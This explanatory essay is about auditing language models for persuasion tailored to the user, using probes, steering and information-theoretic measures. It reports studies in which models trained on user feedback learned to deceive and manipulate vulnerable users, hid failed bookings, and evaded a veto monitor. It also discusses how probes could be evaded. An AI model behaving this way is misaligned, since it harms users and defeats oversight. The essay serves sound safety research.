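# Tailored influence without a readable user representation in language models

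## How language models adapt to users and how probes read them

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a conversation, which includes the user's messages. Two people who ask the same question can therefore get different answers because one spells like a ten-year-old or mentioned a mortgage three messages earlier. Much of this adaptation is desirable, because a nurse and a frightened patient should get different explanations of a drug.

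The case is harder when very many people take moral and political advice from one model. The model could argue for the same policy to each person using whatever arguments that person finds hardest to resist, and nobody would see what the others were told. A programmer can check a suggested fix by running it, but users have no comparable test for an argument about inheritance tax or assisted dying. A model that is good at producing convincing arguments may also produce convincing bad ones faster than its readers can find the flaws.

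Users' own impressions are a poor guide to whether a model has influenced them. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted decisions, an agent that drew on personal context moved participants' rankings toward its own position, with odds ratios of 2.04 to 2.53 on three measures (a ratio of 2 means the odds of an outcome double). Participants noticed the personalisation, but on nearly every question about the agent, such as whether it was trustworthy, competent or correct, the researchers detected no change in their answers. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found a similar pattern in shopping, where the stakes are lower. When a chatbot was instructed to promote sponsored products and conceal that it was doing so, only 9.5% of users detected the bias, 8.4 percentage points fewer than when it had no instruction to conceal.

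An auditor might therefore look inside the model. The idea grew partly out of work on transparency for users. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built a panel beside the chat window that displays the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, as inferred from the model's internal state. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the term "user model" for all the inferences a model makes about its user, and cites an earlier argument that showing them to the user is ethically necessary. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, suggest using the same kind of tool to study manipulation over long conversations. A small extension of this work would be an alarm that reads user attributes from the model's internals during each conversation, tests whether they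 shape the advice, and flags the conversations in which they do.

### Activations, probes and steering

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each list passes through a stack of layers, which add to it using the lists at earlier positions in the text. The final list at the last position determines how probable each next token is. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one position. In Llama-2-Chat-13B, the open model that Chen and colleagues studied, an activation has 5,120 numbers, and a single number usually has no meaning that a person could name.

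A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from such a list. To build one for "this user is over 64", a researcher collects conversations and labels each by whether the user is over 64. She runs every conversation through the model and saves one activation from each, always from the same layer and the same position. Then she fits a set of weights, one for each entry. The probe multiplies each entry by its weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a function that squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

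p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w the weights and b a constant. Researchers call such a probe linear because it uses a weighted sum. Training adjusts w and b, without changing the language model, until p is high for the older users and low for the rest. The probe is then judged on conversations that were not used in training.

Suppose an activation has only three entries, 2, −1 and 0.5, the fitted weights are 1.5, 0.5 and −2, and b is zero. The weighted sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives p ≈ 0.82. This is above a threshold of 0.5, so the probe classifies the user as older.

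A good probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model's answers depend on it. Researchers test for that dependence by steering, which means changing the activations during a run and seeing whether the answers change. They usually add a fixed direction v, multiplied by a strength N, to the activation h, so that it becomes h + Nv. The direction can be the probe's own weights. If we subtract the weights from the toy activation above, it becomes 0.5, −1.5 and 2.5, the weighted sum drops to −5, and the probe's reading falls below 0.01. This drop follows from the arithmetic and would happen with any probe, so the evidence has to come from the text the model then writes. If the model stops recommending retirement communities, the direction had something to do with how it treats older users.

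### Reading an attribute and changing it

The claim that models carry readable user attributes starts with the experiment behind the dashboard. Chen and colleagues could not find a large set of human conversations with demographic labels, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat role-play users of a given age group, gender, education level or socioeconomic status. The resulting 13,900 conversations averaged 7.5 turns. GPT-4 then guessed the attributes from the text and agreed with the assigned label in 88% of the conversations for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status. It often could not tell a user's education level unless the user stated it explicitly.

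They trained two kinds of probe. For the reading probes, they added an unfinished sentence after the user's last message, such as "I think the age of this user is", with "age" replaced by "gender" or another attribute as needed. They then took the activation at the sentence's final token, just before the model would complete it. The control probes used the activation at the end of the user's own message, just before the model would normally begin its answer. They used four-fifths of the conversations for training and the rest for testing.

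For the steering test, they wrote 30 questions per attribute whose answers might depend on that attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They pushed the activations at layers 20 to 29 toward each of two contrasting users, such as an adolescent and an older adult, and asked GPT-4 to match each answer to its user.

| Attribute | Reading probe: accuracy | Control probe: accuracy | Reading probe: steering success | Control probe: steering success |
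|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 93% | 97% |

The steering figures should be discounted somewhat, because a judge who guessed would get half the pairs right and the questions were ones where the attribute ought to matter. Still, steering had some effects that nobody was looking for. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model at first offered both direct and connecting flights. With the user's socioeconomic status set to low, it falsely stated that no direct flights existed. A user who received this answer would have no reason to suspect that the model's estimate of their income had caused it.

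The table also shows that the probe that reads better steers worse on every attribute, which is awkward for auditors. Chen and colleagues suspect that the control probes steer better because their training activations came from the point where the model is preparing to answer many different requests, whereas the reading probes were trained on the narrow task of naming an attribute. Whatever the reason, the best direction for reading an attribute need not be the one through which the attribute most affects the answer. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), a probe could read the gender of the name at the end of a message with a peak accuracy of 0.717, even though the name had no effect on the answers.

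For an auditor, the best argument for probes is that a model may not state what it has inferred about a user. When Chen and colleagues asked Llama-2-Chat for the user's gender in a user message, the model declined to guess in 88% of conversations and answered correctly in only 10%, while the reading probe was correct in 94%. In one conversation that they examined layer by layer, the intermediate layers already favoured the correct gender, and the last two layers overrode it with a refusal. Safety training had changed what the model would state about the user but had not removed the underlying information.

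Evidence that the probes work on real people is mixed. Chen and colleagues tested their gender probes, without retraining, on comments by 3,044 Reddit users, five comments each. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on men and on women) was a respectable 0.85 for the reading probe and 0.70 for the control probe, though Reddit comments are not requests for advice. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two more recent models, using human conversations with chatbots. Most of these probes beat simple baselines, but their best scores were only around 40 out of 100 across all the groups in an attribute, and around 70 for two groups of equal size. Chen and colleagues point out that their probes' accuracy rises with depth, which suggests that the probes detect more than the raw text. Wording alone may still account for some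 of that accuracy. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) re-examined four well-known probing claims, including the claim that models represent their users' demographics, and found that the input text by itself largely explains some of the four.

### The user and the model's picture of the user

For an auditor studying how a model treats people, the attributes its activations assign to them matter more than their true attributes. In a study by Chen and colleagues, 19 people used the dashboard while asking a chatbot for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, it was more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). It classified one man who had not mentioned his gender as a woman, and the chatbot suggested dresses to him. The researchers saw several cases like this,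 in which the probe was wrong about the user but matched the model's behavior, which is what a safeguard needs to track.

It is unclear what the probes detect in those conversations. A language model that role-plays "a female user" tends to use stereotypes, so a probe trained on the result may have learned to detect the stereotypes. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tried to separate stated attributes from stereotypes. They assembled 14,000 conversations from templates. The user opens with an introduction that either states an attribute ("I am a 16-year-old") or states none, then makes six rounds of requests about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits. The items in these requests are either neutral, like bread, or stereotypical, like miso soup for Asian users. The researchers trained the probes only on the introductions and included an extra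 category for "no information". They tested three small open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

Even when users had said nothing about themselves, stereotyped conversation often led probes to assign them to a demographic group. After six rounds of stereotypically Asian items, the probe on Gemma classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral items. On Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. When asked directly about the user's race or gender, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. Yet when the user asked for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

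When the conversation stereotypically suggested a different group from the one the user had stated, the statement usually helped the probe identify the user correctly, but not always. On Gemma, for non-binary users, white users and anyone with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probe predicted the stereotyped group in 56.4% to 74.2% of conversations and the stated group in 23.9% to 39.3%. On Llama, which retained stated identities best, the probe still predicted the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Gemma's answers also shifted toward the stereotype. On questions where gender was relevant but not the subject, mentions of the stereotyped gender rose by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points.

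Steering corrected some of this. When Neplenbroek and colleagues pushed the activations toward the group the user had stated, the models gave that group the highest probability in more than 77% of conversations, and in all conversations for many groups. When the push was too strong, the models answered with just the name of the group. But for users who had never said who they were, pushing toward "no information" mostly failed, and answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often than before. This matters for auditing because the obvious way to test whether a model's representation of the user shaped its advice is to remove the representation and ask again, but in these models the researchers could replace one representation with another far more easily than they could remove it.

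The probe readings also call for some caution, because in neutral conversations, which gave no cues about the user's age, the age probe on Llama and Gemma drifted toward "child". A probe trained on one-line introductions may give wrong readings six rounds later.

### Personality and persuasion

An adviser that tailored its political arguments would find it more useful to know how a person responds to pressure than to know their age or gender, which are easier to label. Jaipersaud and colleagues come closest to probing for this. They trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, using synthetic dialogues between a persuader and a listener, with about 100 examples per class. One probe predicted whether the persuasion succeeded. Five more predicted whether the listener was high or low on each of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and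 neuroticism), and another classified the persuader's strategy as an appeal to logic, emotion or credibility.

On synthetic dialogues, the success probe separated successes from failures perfectly by the second-to-last turn. On real conversations in which one person asked another to give to charity, its performance peaked at turns 8, 10 and 12 of about 20, when people typically said whether they would donate. The probe therefore seems largely to detect a stated yes or no, which is easier than detecting that someone is being persuaded. Politeness also caused errors. In one failed conversation, the probe's estimate of success dropped sharply when the listener refused, then rose again as the two wished each other a nice day.

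On personality, the probes did slightly better than prompted models for extraversion but worse for conscientiousness and agreeableness, and no method was best across all the traits. The researchers attributed this to how little a short chat reveals, since it is hard to tell whether someone is introverted from a few lines about a charity. Still, a very low reading for agreeableness or a very high one for neuroticism at turns 3 to 5 identified a large share of the people who would later refuse, with few false alarms, though the opposite readings did not identify those who would agree.

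This work is attractive for a safeguard mostly because probes need little computation. Once the model has computed its activations, a probe adds little more than a weighted sum, so an auditor could run dozens of probes on every turn of every conversation. But Llama-3.2-3B was reading transcripts that people or other models had written. The experiment shows that a model's activations can carry information about a listener's traits and about how a conversation is going. It does not show that a persuading model uses this information, including the attributes that matter most for political advice, to choose its next argument. The experiment included no steering test, which might have shown this.

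### The assumption behind the alarm

The proposed safeguard assumes that the model's activations represent information about the user in a form that a probe can pick out with a weighted sum, and that the model's advice depends on that representation. In the experiments above this was often true, at least for attributes the researchers had chosen in advance and in models that nobody had trained to evade a probe. It is not guaranteed in general. A model might spread information about a user across so many activations that no single one holds much of it, or it might respond to a user's phrasing without inferring anything about the user. Training that penalises whatever a probe detects might also teach the model to keep tailoring its advice in ways the probe misses. In any of these cases the probe would detect nothing, just as it would if the model gave everyone the same advice.

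## What counts as tailored influence

An auditor needs a definition of tailored influence that doesn't refer to the model's internals. A definition that required a readable representation of the user would exclude a model that tailored its advice without one. The definition can therefore refer only to the question, the user, the answer and what the user does with the answer.

### Changing only the user

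Suppose two users who differ only in age ask a model whether the government should raise inheritance tax. A difference between their two answers is weak evidence of tailoring, because a language model's output is partly random and the same person asking twice would also get two different texts. The model tailors on age if changing only the user's age changes the distribution of its answers, meaning how often it gives each possible answer.

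Information theory has a measure for this kind of dependence, the conditional mutual information between the answer and the attribute, given the question:

I(Y; A | Q) = Σ_q P(q) Σ_a P(a | q) Σ_y P(y | q, a) · log₂ [ P(y | q, a) / P(y | q) ]

Q is the question, A the user attribute and Y the answer. The small letters are particular values of each, and the sums run over all of them. P(q) is how often users ask question q, and P(a | q) is the share of those users who have attribute a. P(y | q, a) is the probability that the model gives such a user answer y, and P(y | q) is the probability of that answer across everyone who asks q. If the answer probabilities for each question are the same whatever the user's attribute, every fraction equals 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the total is 0. Otherwise the total is positive. The total measures, in bits, how much an answer reveals on average about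 the user's attribute once the question is known.

Suppose half the people asking about inheritance tax are old and half are young. The model opens with an argument about family homes in 80% of its answers to older users and 20% of its answers to younger ones. The remaining answers open with an argument about public services. Each opening appears in half of all answers, and the measure comes to 0.28 bits. It would be 1 bit if the opening always identified the user's age group.

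An auditor who computes this from conversation logs can be misled. Perhaps older users more often write from a country with a different tax law, and the model adjusts to the country. The measure is then above zero even if the model ignores age completely. To rule this out, the auditor has to set the attribute herself:

I_do(Y; A | Q) = Σ_q P(q) Σ_a π(a) Σ_y P(y | q, do(a)) · log₂ [ P(y | q, do(a)) / P_π(y | q) ]

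The notation do(a), from causal inference, means that the auditor gives the user attribute a and changes nothing else except what a causes. Old and young users then write from the same mix of countries, so the country no longer contributes. The auditor chooses the weights π(a), for instance one half for each age group, and P_π(y | q) is the probability of answer y averaged over the groups with those weights.

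To test the effect of a user's age, an auditor can change only what the model receives: one stated fact ("I am 71"), a stored profile, or the spelling, references and worries that tend to come with being 71. These interventions can give different results, because a model might ignore a stated age and still respond to the phrasing. Estimating tailored influence from samples of long texts is a separate problem, which auditors approach by comparing the answers given to matched users.

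### From a different answer to a different belief

Tailoring becomes influence when it changes what the user comes to believe or choose. To test for that, we keep the reader the same and swap the answer. For users with attribute a, let Y_a be the answer the model gives them and Y_a′ the answer it would have given had they had attribute a′ instead. Let B(y) be a user's belief or choice after reading answer y. Then the influence due to tailoring is

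Δ = E[B(Y_a)] − E[B(Y_a′)]

where E is an average over those users and over the model's random choice of words. If 71-year-olds end up supporting the tax equally often after reading the answers meant for 25-year-olds, Δ is zero and the tailoring made no difference to their view.

The auditor has to define B in advance. Simple wording changes a child's beliefs in one sense, because a child may learn nothing from an explanation of vaccines written for adults. If B is the option the child favours rather than how much the child understands, simpler wording mostly doesn't count as influence, though text that is easy to read can also be more convincing. Similarly, a model that answers slang with slang is tailoring its style, but whether this influences anyone is an empirical question.

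Sycophancy overlaps more with tailored influence. A sycophantic model agrees with whatever the user seems to think, so it tailors its answers to her opinion. This is influence if she ends up more convinced of that opinion than she would have been by the answer the model gives someone who holds the opposite one. Sycophancy strengthens the opinions people already have, but a model with an agenda could use different arguments to bring everyone to the same conclusion, and an auditor who tested only for sycophancy would miss it.

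### How this differs from manipulation

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reviewed existing definitions of manipulation and sorted their ingredients under four headings:

- **Incentive:** the system would get more reward in training by changing people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences. In a diagram of causes and effects, a path runs from the system's action, through the person, to the system's reward.
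- **Intent:** we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective.
- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** on one account, the person would have been better off overall without the system's action.

Tailored influence requires none of these. For example, a medical chatbot that urges only its pregnant users to avoid a certain drug is tailoring its influence, as it should. So a positive finding is a reason to investigate further, and these four headings are a sensible guide for doing so.

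Leaving intent, harm and internal planning out of the definition makes it easier to apply. Carroll and colleagues found no agreed way to measure intent, and they expect that any attempt to say which shifts in people's beliefs are harmful will be politically fraught. They add that a system may use different concepts from humans, so its planning might not look like planning to influence a mind even when that is the result. A definition based on internal planning would then fail for much the same reason that a probe would.

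They raise the objection that dropping intent seems too strict. A system still trying things out in training might do something covert and harmful once, by accident, and this would count as manipulation. Comparing distributions largely resolves this, because one stray answer hardly changes how often a model gives that answer to a group.

Tailoring makes influence covert almost automatically, because a user may know that a model is arguing with her and still have no way of knowing that it argued differently with her neighbour. Carroll and colleagues hold that people who know someone is influencing them are being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they do not. Manipulation therefore seems to need some degree of ignorance.

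### Three hard cases

Suppose a model argues to every user for the same tax, but talks about fairness between siblings to one user and house prices to another. An auditor who records only the conclusion of each answer will get a measure of zero. Summarising the answers can lower the measure but never raise it. If the auditor uses the full text, however, the measure also picks up harmless differences such as greetings. The auditor therefore needs a summary that keeps the arguments but leaves out those differences. The tax example counts as tailored influence if swapping the two users' arguments would have changed how convinced they were.

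A model might also mention a true fact to one user and omit it for another. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who does not want you to board a plane and tells you about real recent crashes. A model that mentioned the crashes only to anxious travellers would pass any fact-check, and no single conversation would contain evidence of a problem. The difference would show up only in how often each group hears the fact. The drug warning for pregnant users has the same form, but pregnancy makes the drug riskier, while a passenger's anxiety does not make a crash more likely.

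In the last case, a model gives everyone the same message, optimised for the average reader. The measure is zero however many people change their minds. The message may well work better on some groups than on others, but that is because the readers differ. An alarm for tailored influence should not go off here, though the persuasion may still be a serious problem that needs a different safeguard.

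### Tailoring learned from user feedback

A model can learn tailored influence without anyone designing it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a developer trains a model on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A user's conversation contains a good deal of information about the person who will rate it, which is usually not true when paid annotators do the rating.

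The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, with simulated users. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations in four kinds of environment. A copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct then rated the replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view, except in the action-advice environment, where GPT-4o-mini rated them. In each round, the researchers trained the model on the top sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones, then used the updated model for the next round.

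| Environment | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user wants support for a harmful habit or plan, such as gambling or theft | Encourage it |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, and the user cannot see the error | Claim success, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Action advice | The user is unsure about trying something risky, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
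| Political questions | The user's question reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

When all the simulated users rewarded such replies, the model learned to give them within a few rounds. At the start, it had almost always behaved well, except in some of the action advice.

Most real users would presumably not reward a therapist for encouraging theft, so in the therapy environment the researchers made only some users "gameable", meaning that they gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. Notes placed before the user's message implied that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while behaving appropriately with the vast majority. The researchers also gave the trained model two nearly identical cases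 that differed only in the user's character traits, and its responses differed. This comparison is a small version of the definition's test, which keeps the question fixed and changes one attribute of the user.

The attribute did not have to be a weakness. In one variant, half the users were gameable, and they differed from the rest only in liking red instead of blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had from the notes about gullibility, possibly because being told that a user is gullible makes a safety-trained model more careful. In another variant, the two groups had identical openings, so the model could tell them apart only by what they said later. It was harmful in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the rest. An auditor's probe for gullibility might have found nothing useful in either variant.

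The choice of weights in the formula also matters when the target group is small. For a model that always gives harmful advice to 2% of users and never to anyone else, the measure is only 0.14 bits if the groups are weighted by size. If they are weighted equally, it is 1 bit, the maximum for two groups.

Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the harm, first by mixing ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy environment, but improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The tests were a poor guide anyway, because when 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no worse than the original.

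They also had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before the model could train on them. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a set of written principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cutoff. In a further version, they used the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking environment, they explicitly told the vetoing model that users could not see the booking errors and that hiding them was deceptive. The trained model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking at all, which was subtler and got past the veto.

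This is an early result, and I would not read the numbers as estimates of what happens in deployed products. The users were simulated and the booking tool always failed. The therapy conversations were one reply long, so we can see that the model tailored its answers and that simulated users rated them highly, but not whether anyone's later choices changed. The action-advice environment did include a simulated choice. Similar harmful behaviour emerged in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

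Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Wen and others in which training on human ratings led models to mislead real annotators. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on "Love" reactions to a chatbot's messages. With the most aggressive setting, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, because affectionate sign-offs had tended to get that reaction. This is the same kind of gaming, but it did not target particular users. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) proposes to measure and detect manipulation that targets the vulnerabilities of people using AI assistants.

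### How much personalisation adds to persuasion

A model can learn to tailor without gaining much by it. The best evidence on the gain comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which later appeared in *Science*. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, most of which tried to change the person's mind on a political issue. They tested three ways of personalising the conversation:

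- They put the participant's initial opinion, and the participant's own explanation of it, into the model's instructions.
- They trained models on past conversations labelled with this information and nine further facts, such as age, gender and party.
- They trained a second model on the same information to pick the most persuasive of several candidate replies.

Averaged across the methods and studies, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points of opinion change (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point in any of the studies. By comparison, a conversation in the average condition moved opinions by 9.4 points. Telling the model to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the basic instruction.

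Other studies disagree about whether tailoring makes messages more persuasive. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) summarises one set of experiments in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles beat generic ones, and another that found only modest gains over a well-written generic message. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, reports research in which highly customised messages worked no better than a single basic argument. The evidence is also thin, since *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly implemented personalisation.

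Some smaller experiments found larger effects, including the one on AI-assisted decisions in which an agent with personal context shifted people's rankings. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people debated a chatbot while wearing a headset that could pass their heart rate and pupil size to the model. With the sensor data, opinions moved 0.57 points further toward the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). But the model was also instructed to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, and it asked fewer questions. A more assertive style might explain the larger shift, even if the model learned nothing useful about the person.

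*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) comes closest to the swap in the definition of Δ, because some participants received charity appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person. These appeals consistently did worse than correctly personalised ones, but correct personalisation beat a generic appeal in only one of the two studies. Comparing personalised messages with generic ones can therefore miss an effect that swapping the answers would reveal, although some of that effect may come from readers noticing that a message was not meant for them.

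AI can also be very persuasive without being given a profile of its listener. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including elite competitive debaters. The models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, although months later the models' own effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The study did not test what personalisation adds. Its evidence suggests that the models' advantage came from the quantity of information they gave. A model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and its advantage over the debaters disappeared when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did. The paper leaves open whether making more claims may help because each listener is then more likely to hear the argument they are most receptive to. If so, volume partly substitutes for tailoring,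 since a model that makes many arguments has less need to know which one will work.

I think this is decent evidence that giving current models a demographic profile adds little to political persuasion on average. It is weaker evidence about tailored influence as a whole, because the "unpersonalised" models in the 2025 experiments could still read and respond to everything the participant wrote. The 0.43 points measure the effect of extra information about the user, beyond what the model picked up from the conversation. In the same experiments, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message. Some of this difference may come from adapting to the listener, though conversations also let a model say more.

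A small average effect can also come from a large effect on a few people. If personalisation moved 2% of participants by about 21 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average gain would again be 0.43 points. Nothing in the results suggests that this happened, but the average alone can't rule it out. The possibility matters because Williams and colleagues found that training concentrated the harm on a vulnerable minority.

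## What counts as a user representation, and what makes it readable

An auditor who has found tailored influence by comparing answers will next want to know where in the model it arises. People usually ask whether the model "represents" the user, but that word covers three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

- **Present:** the activations contain information about a user attribute, meaning that they follow one distribution for users who have it and another for users who do not.
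- **Extractable:** a stated kind of reader, such as a linear probe, can recover the attribute from the activations.
- **Used:** the attribute affects the answer through these activations, so changing them changes the answer.

A user representation has to be present and used. It is readable if a stated class of readers can also extract it.

A probe can sometimes extract a user attribute that the model hardly uses. A forum post, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, describes a small Llama model whose activations separated four age groups linearly, although the model rarely acknowledged the user's age or acted on it. To test whether a model uses an attribute, a researcher has to trace the attribute's effect through to the answer. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how a user's attributes change the internal representation, and then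 how changes in the representation affect what the model writes. They report that the representation played a causal role in every model they tested. The proposed alarm would fail if the model used an attribute that the auditor's probes could not extract.

### Usable information

Whether something is readable depends on who is reading. Suppose an army intercepts its enemy's encrypted messages. In Shannon's information theory, the messages contain full information about the enemy's plans, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. A clerk with a pencil would learn nothing. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from an example like this and define a measure that depends on the reader. Applied to a user attribute A and activations H, it is

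I_V(H → A) = min_{f ∈ V} E[−log₂ f(a)] − min_{f ∈ V} E[−log₂ f(a | h)]

V is the class of readers the auditor allows, for instance all linear probes. Each reader f assigns a probability to every possible value of the attribute, and its penalty is −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the true value. The penalty is zero if that probability was 1, 1 bit if it was one half, and large if it was close to zero. The first term is the lowest average penalty that any reader in V can achieve without seeing the activations, and the second is the lowest with them. The difference measures how much the activations help readers in V predict the attribute.

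Suppose half the users are old and half are young. Without the activations, the best prediction gives each group a probability of one half, for a log loss of 1 bit. If the best linear probe gives the true group a probability of 0.8 in every conversation, its log loss is 0.32 bits, so the activations contain 0.68 bits of linearly usable information about age.

If V contains every possible function, the measure becomes Shannon's mutual information, the quantity behind the earlier definition of tailoring. A smaller class extracts at most that much information, provided its readers can at least output how common each group is, and it may extract far less. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that activations can encode an attribute in a highly nonlinear form, so that the total information is high but the linearly usable part is low. The claim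 "this model has no readable representation of age" is therefore incomplete until the auditor says which readers she tried, and on which layers and positions.

Computation cannot add Shannon information about the user, but it can add usable information. Decrypting a message, for example, lets a reader with limited computing power use information that a reader with unlimited computing power could already extract. The layers of a language model can have the same effect. In the dashboard experiments, probe accuracy rose with depth because earlier layers had put information already in the text into a form that a weighted sum could pick out. A layer can also make an attribute harder to extract.

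*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity* also defines a conditional version, which measures how much a set of activations adds, for a given class of readers, to what another variable already provides. Using the user's text as that variable addresses Garg's objection that the text alone explains much of what probes detect. An auditor who reports this measure separates what the model has inferred from what any simple classifier could pick up from the user's messages.

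A measured value of zero is an estimate and can be far from the true value. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on this error. The limit shrinks with the square root of the number of labelled conversations and grows with the complexity of the probes. If the probes never give any outcome a probability below about 2%, then with 10,000 labelled conversations the limit is at least 0.28 bits at 90% confidence. If only 2% of users have an attribute, the activations cannot contain more than 0.14 bits about it, so this limit alone would not rule out that the probes could read the attribute perfectly. Real estimates are usually closer than this worst-case limit, but an auditor looking for harm to a small minority still needs far more examples of that minority than a random sample provides.

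An alarm also has to work on one conversation at a time, whereas the measure is an average. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure for single cases, which can be negative when the reader would have done better to ignore its input. An attribute can therefore be readable on average but misleading in the conversation that sets off the alarm.

### From the user to the answer

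If a model's answers depend on the user, then something inside the model must carry that dependence. The argument follows from how a language model works:

1. The user's attribute affects the text the model receives, including any stored profile.
2. The model computes its activations from that text. Its weights are the same for everyone, and it has no other access to the user.
3. The activations determine the probability of each possible next token. The draw among those tokens is random, and the randomness does not depend on the user.
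4. Every later token of the answer follows in the same way.

At each stage, the user can affect the next one only through the one before it. If old and young users produced activations with exactly the same distribution, the model would draw their answers from the same distribution too. Information theory states this as the data-processing inequality. For attribute A, text X, activations H, answer Y and question Q,

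I(A; Y | Q) ≤ I(A; H | Q) ≤ I(A; X | Q)

If a model tailors its output to a user, its activations must contain information about that user, even when no representation of the user is readable. In the earlier example about inheritance tax, the model's opening arguments contained 0.28 bits of information about the user's age group, so its activations must contain at least as much. If a probe extracts none, the information is in a form or a place that the probe does not cover.

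The right-hand side of the inequality shows how little it takes for an attribute to be present. At the lowest layer, the activations are little more than the text rewritten as numbers, so they contain nearly everything the text reveals about the user. Any attribute a person's spelling gives away is present in this sense, even if the model does nothing with it. An auditor therefore mostly wants to know about extraction and use.

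The argument also requires that H cover the whole system. In one method that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, a second model picked the most persuasive of several candidate replies. Such a system could tailor its replies even if the first model wrote the same candidates for every user. The dependence on the user would then run through the second model's activations, and an alarm attached to the first model would have nothing to detect.

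The conclusion applies to all layers and positions taken together, so it doesn't guarantee that an auditor's probe will find the attribute in any one activation. The model computes a single token's probabilities from the final-layer activation at the last position, so any effect the user has on that token must pass through that activation. Over a long answer, however, the effect may be spread over hundreds of these activations, each only slightly different for older users. Below the final layer, no single activation has to contain the attribute. The model doesn't need to keep a running summary of the person, because a phrase from the user's second message stays in the activations at its own position, and later positions can attend to it whenever it is relevant.

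The argument also doesn't show that the model has a concept such as "elderly". The final activation only has to shift word probabilities, for instance by making "home" more likely and "services" less likely. An auditor with enough conversations could estimate a user's age from that shift, so it counts as information about age. But a representation of the user should affect answers on more than one subject, and this shift might affect only answers about tax, not which phone the model recommends to the same person.

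### Revealed beliefs

Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce turn that idea into a test in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025). In their opening example, a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks about the exchange rate with the US dollar, and the model gives the rate for the euro. If the user asks "what is the capital", it answers "Paris". A single assumption about where the user lives explains both answers. If the user had mentioned Tokyo's Shibuya Crossing instead, both would have been about Japan.

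The researchers find such an assumption by appending follow-up requests to a conversation. The answers to these requests depend on the attribute, such as where to renew a driving licence. They sample the model's answers, and a second language model judges which value of the attribute each answer presupposes, with "none of the above" as an option. They combine the judgements into what they call the model's revealed belief. "Belief" here is shorthand for a pattern in the answers.

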